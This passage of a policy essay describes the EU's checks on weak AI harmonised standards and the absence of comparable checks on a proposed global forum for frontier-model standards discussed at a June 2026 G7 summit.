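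The EU has some protection against a committee that writes a weak standard. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference in the Official Journal, in which case the standard creates no presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which carry the same presumption. To use these powers well, the Commission needs technical staff who can recognise a weak standard, and it competes with AI companies to hire them.

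No comparable check exists on an international standard for frontier models. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI chief executives and Trump discussed what OpenAI's Chris Lehane called a global forum for AI standards. Such a forum could stop a company from choosing whichever country had the most convenient test. It could also give the companies that helped found it early influence over every member country's rules, unless governments controlled the votes and paid for independent experts to attend.
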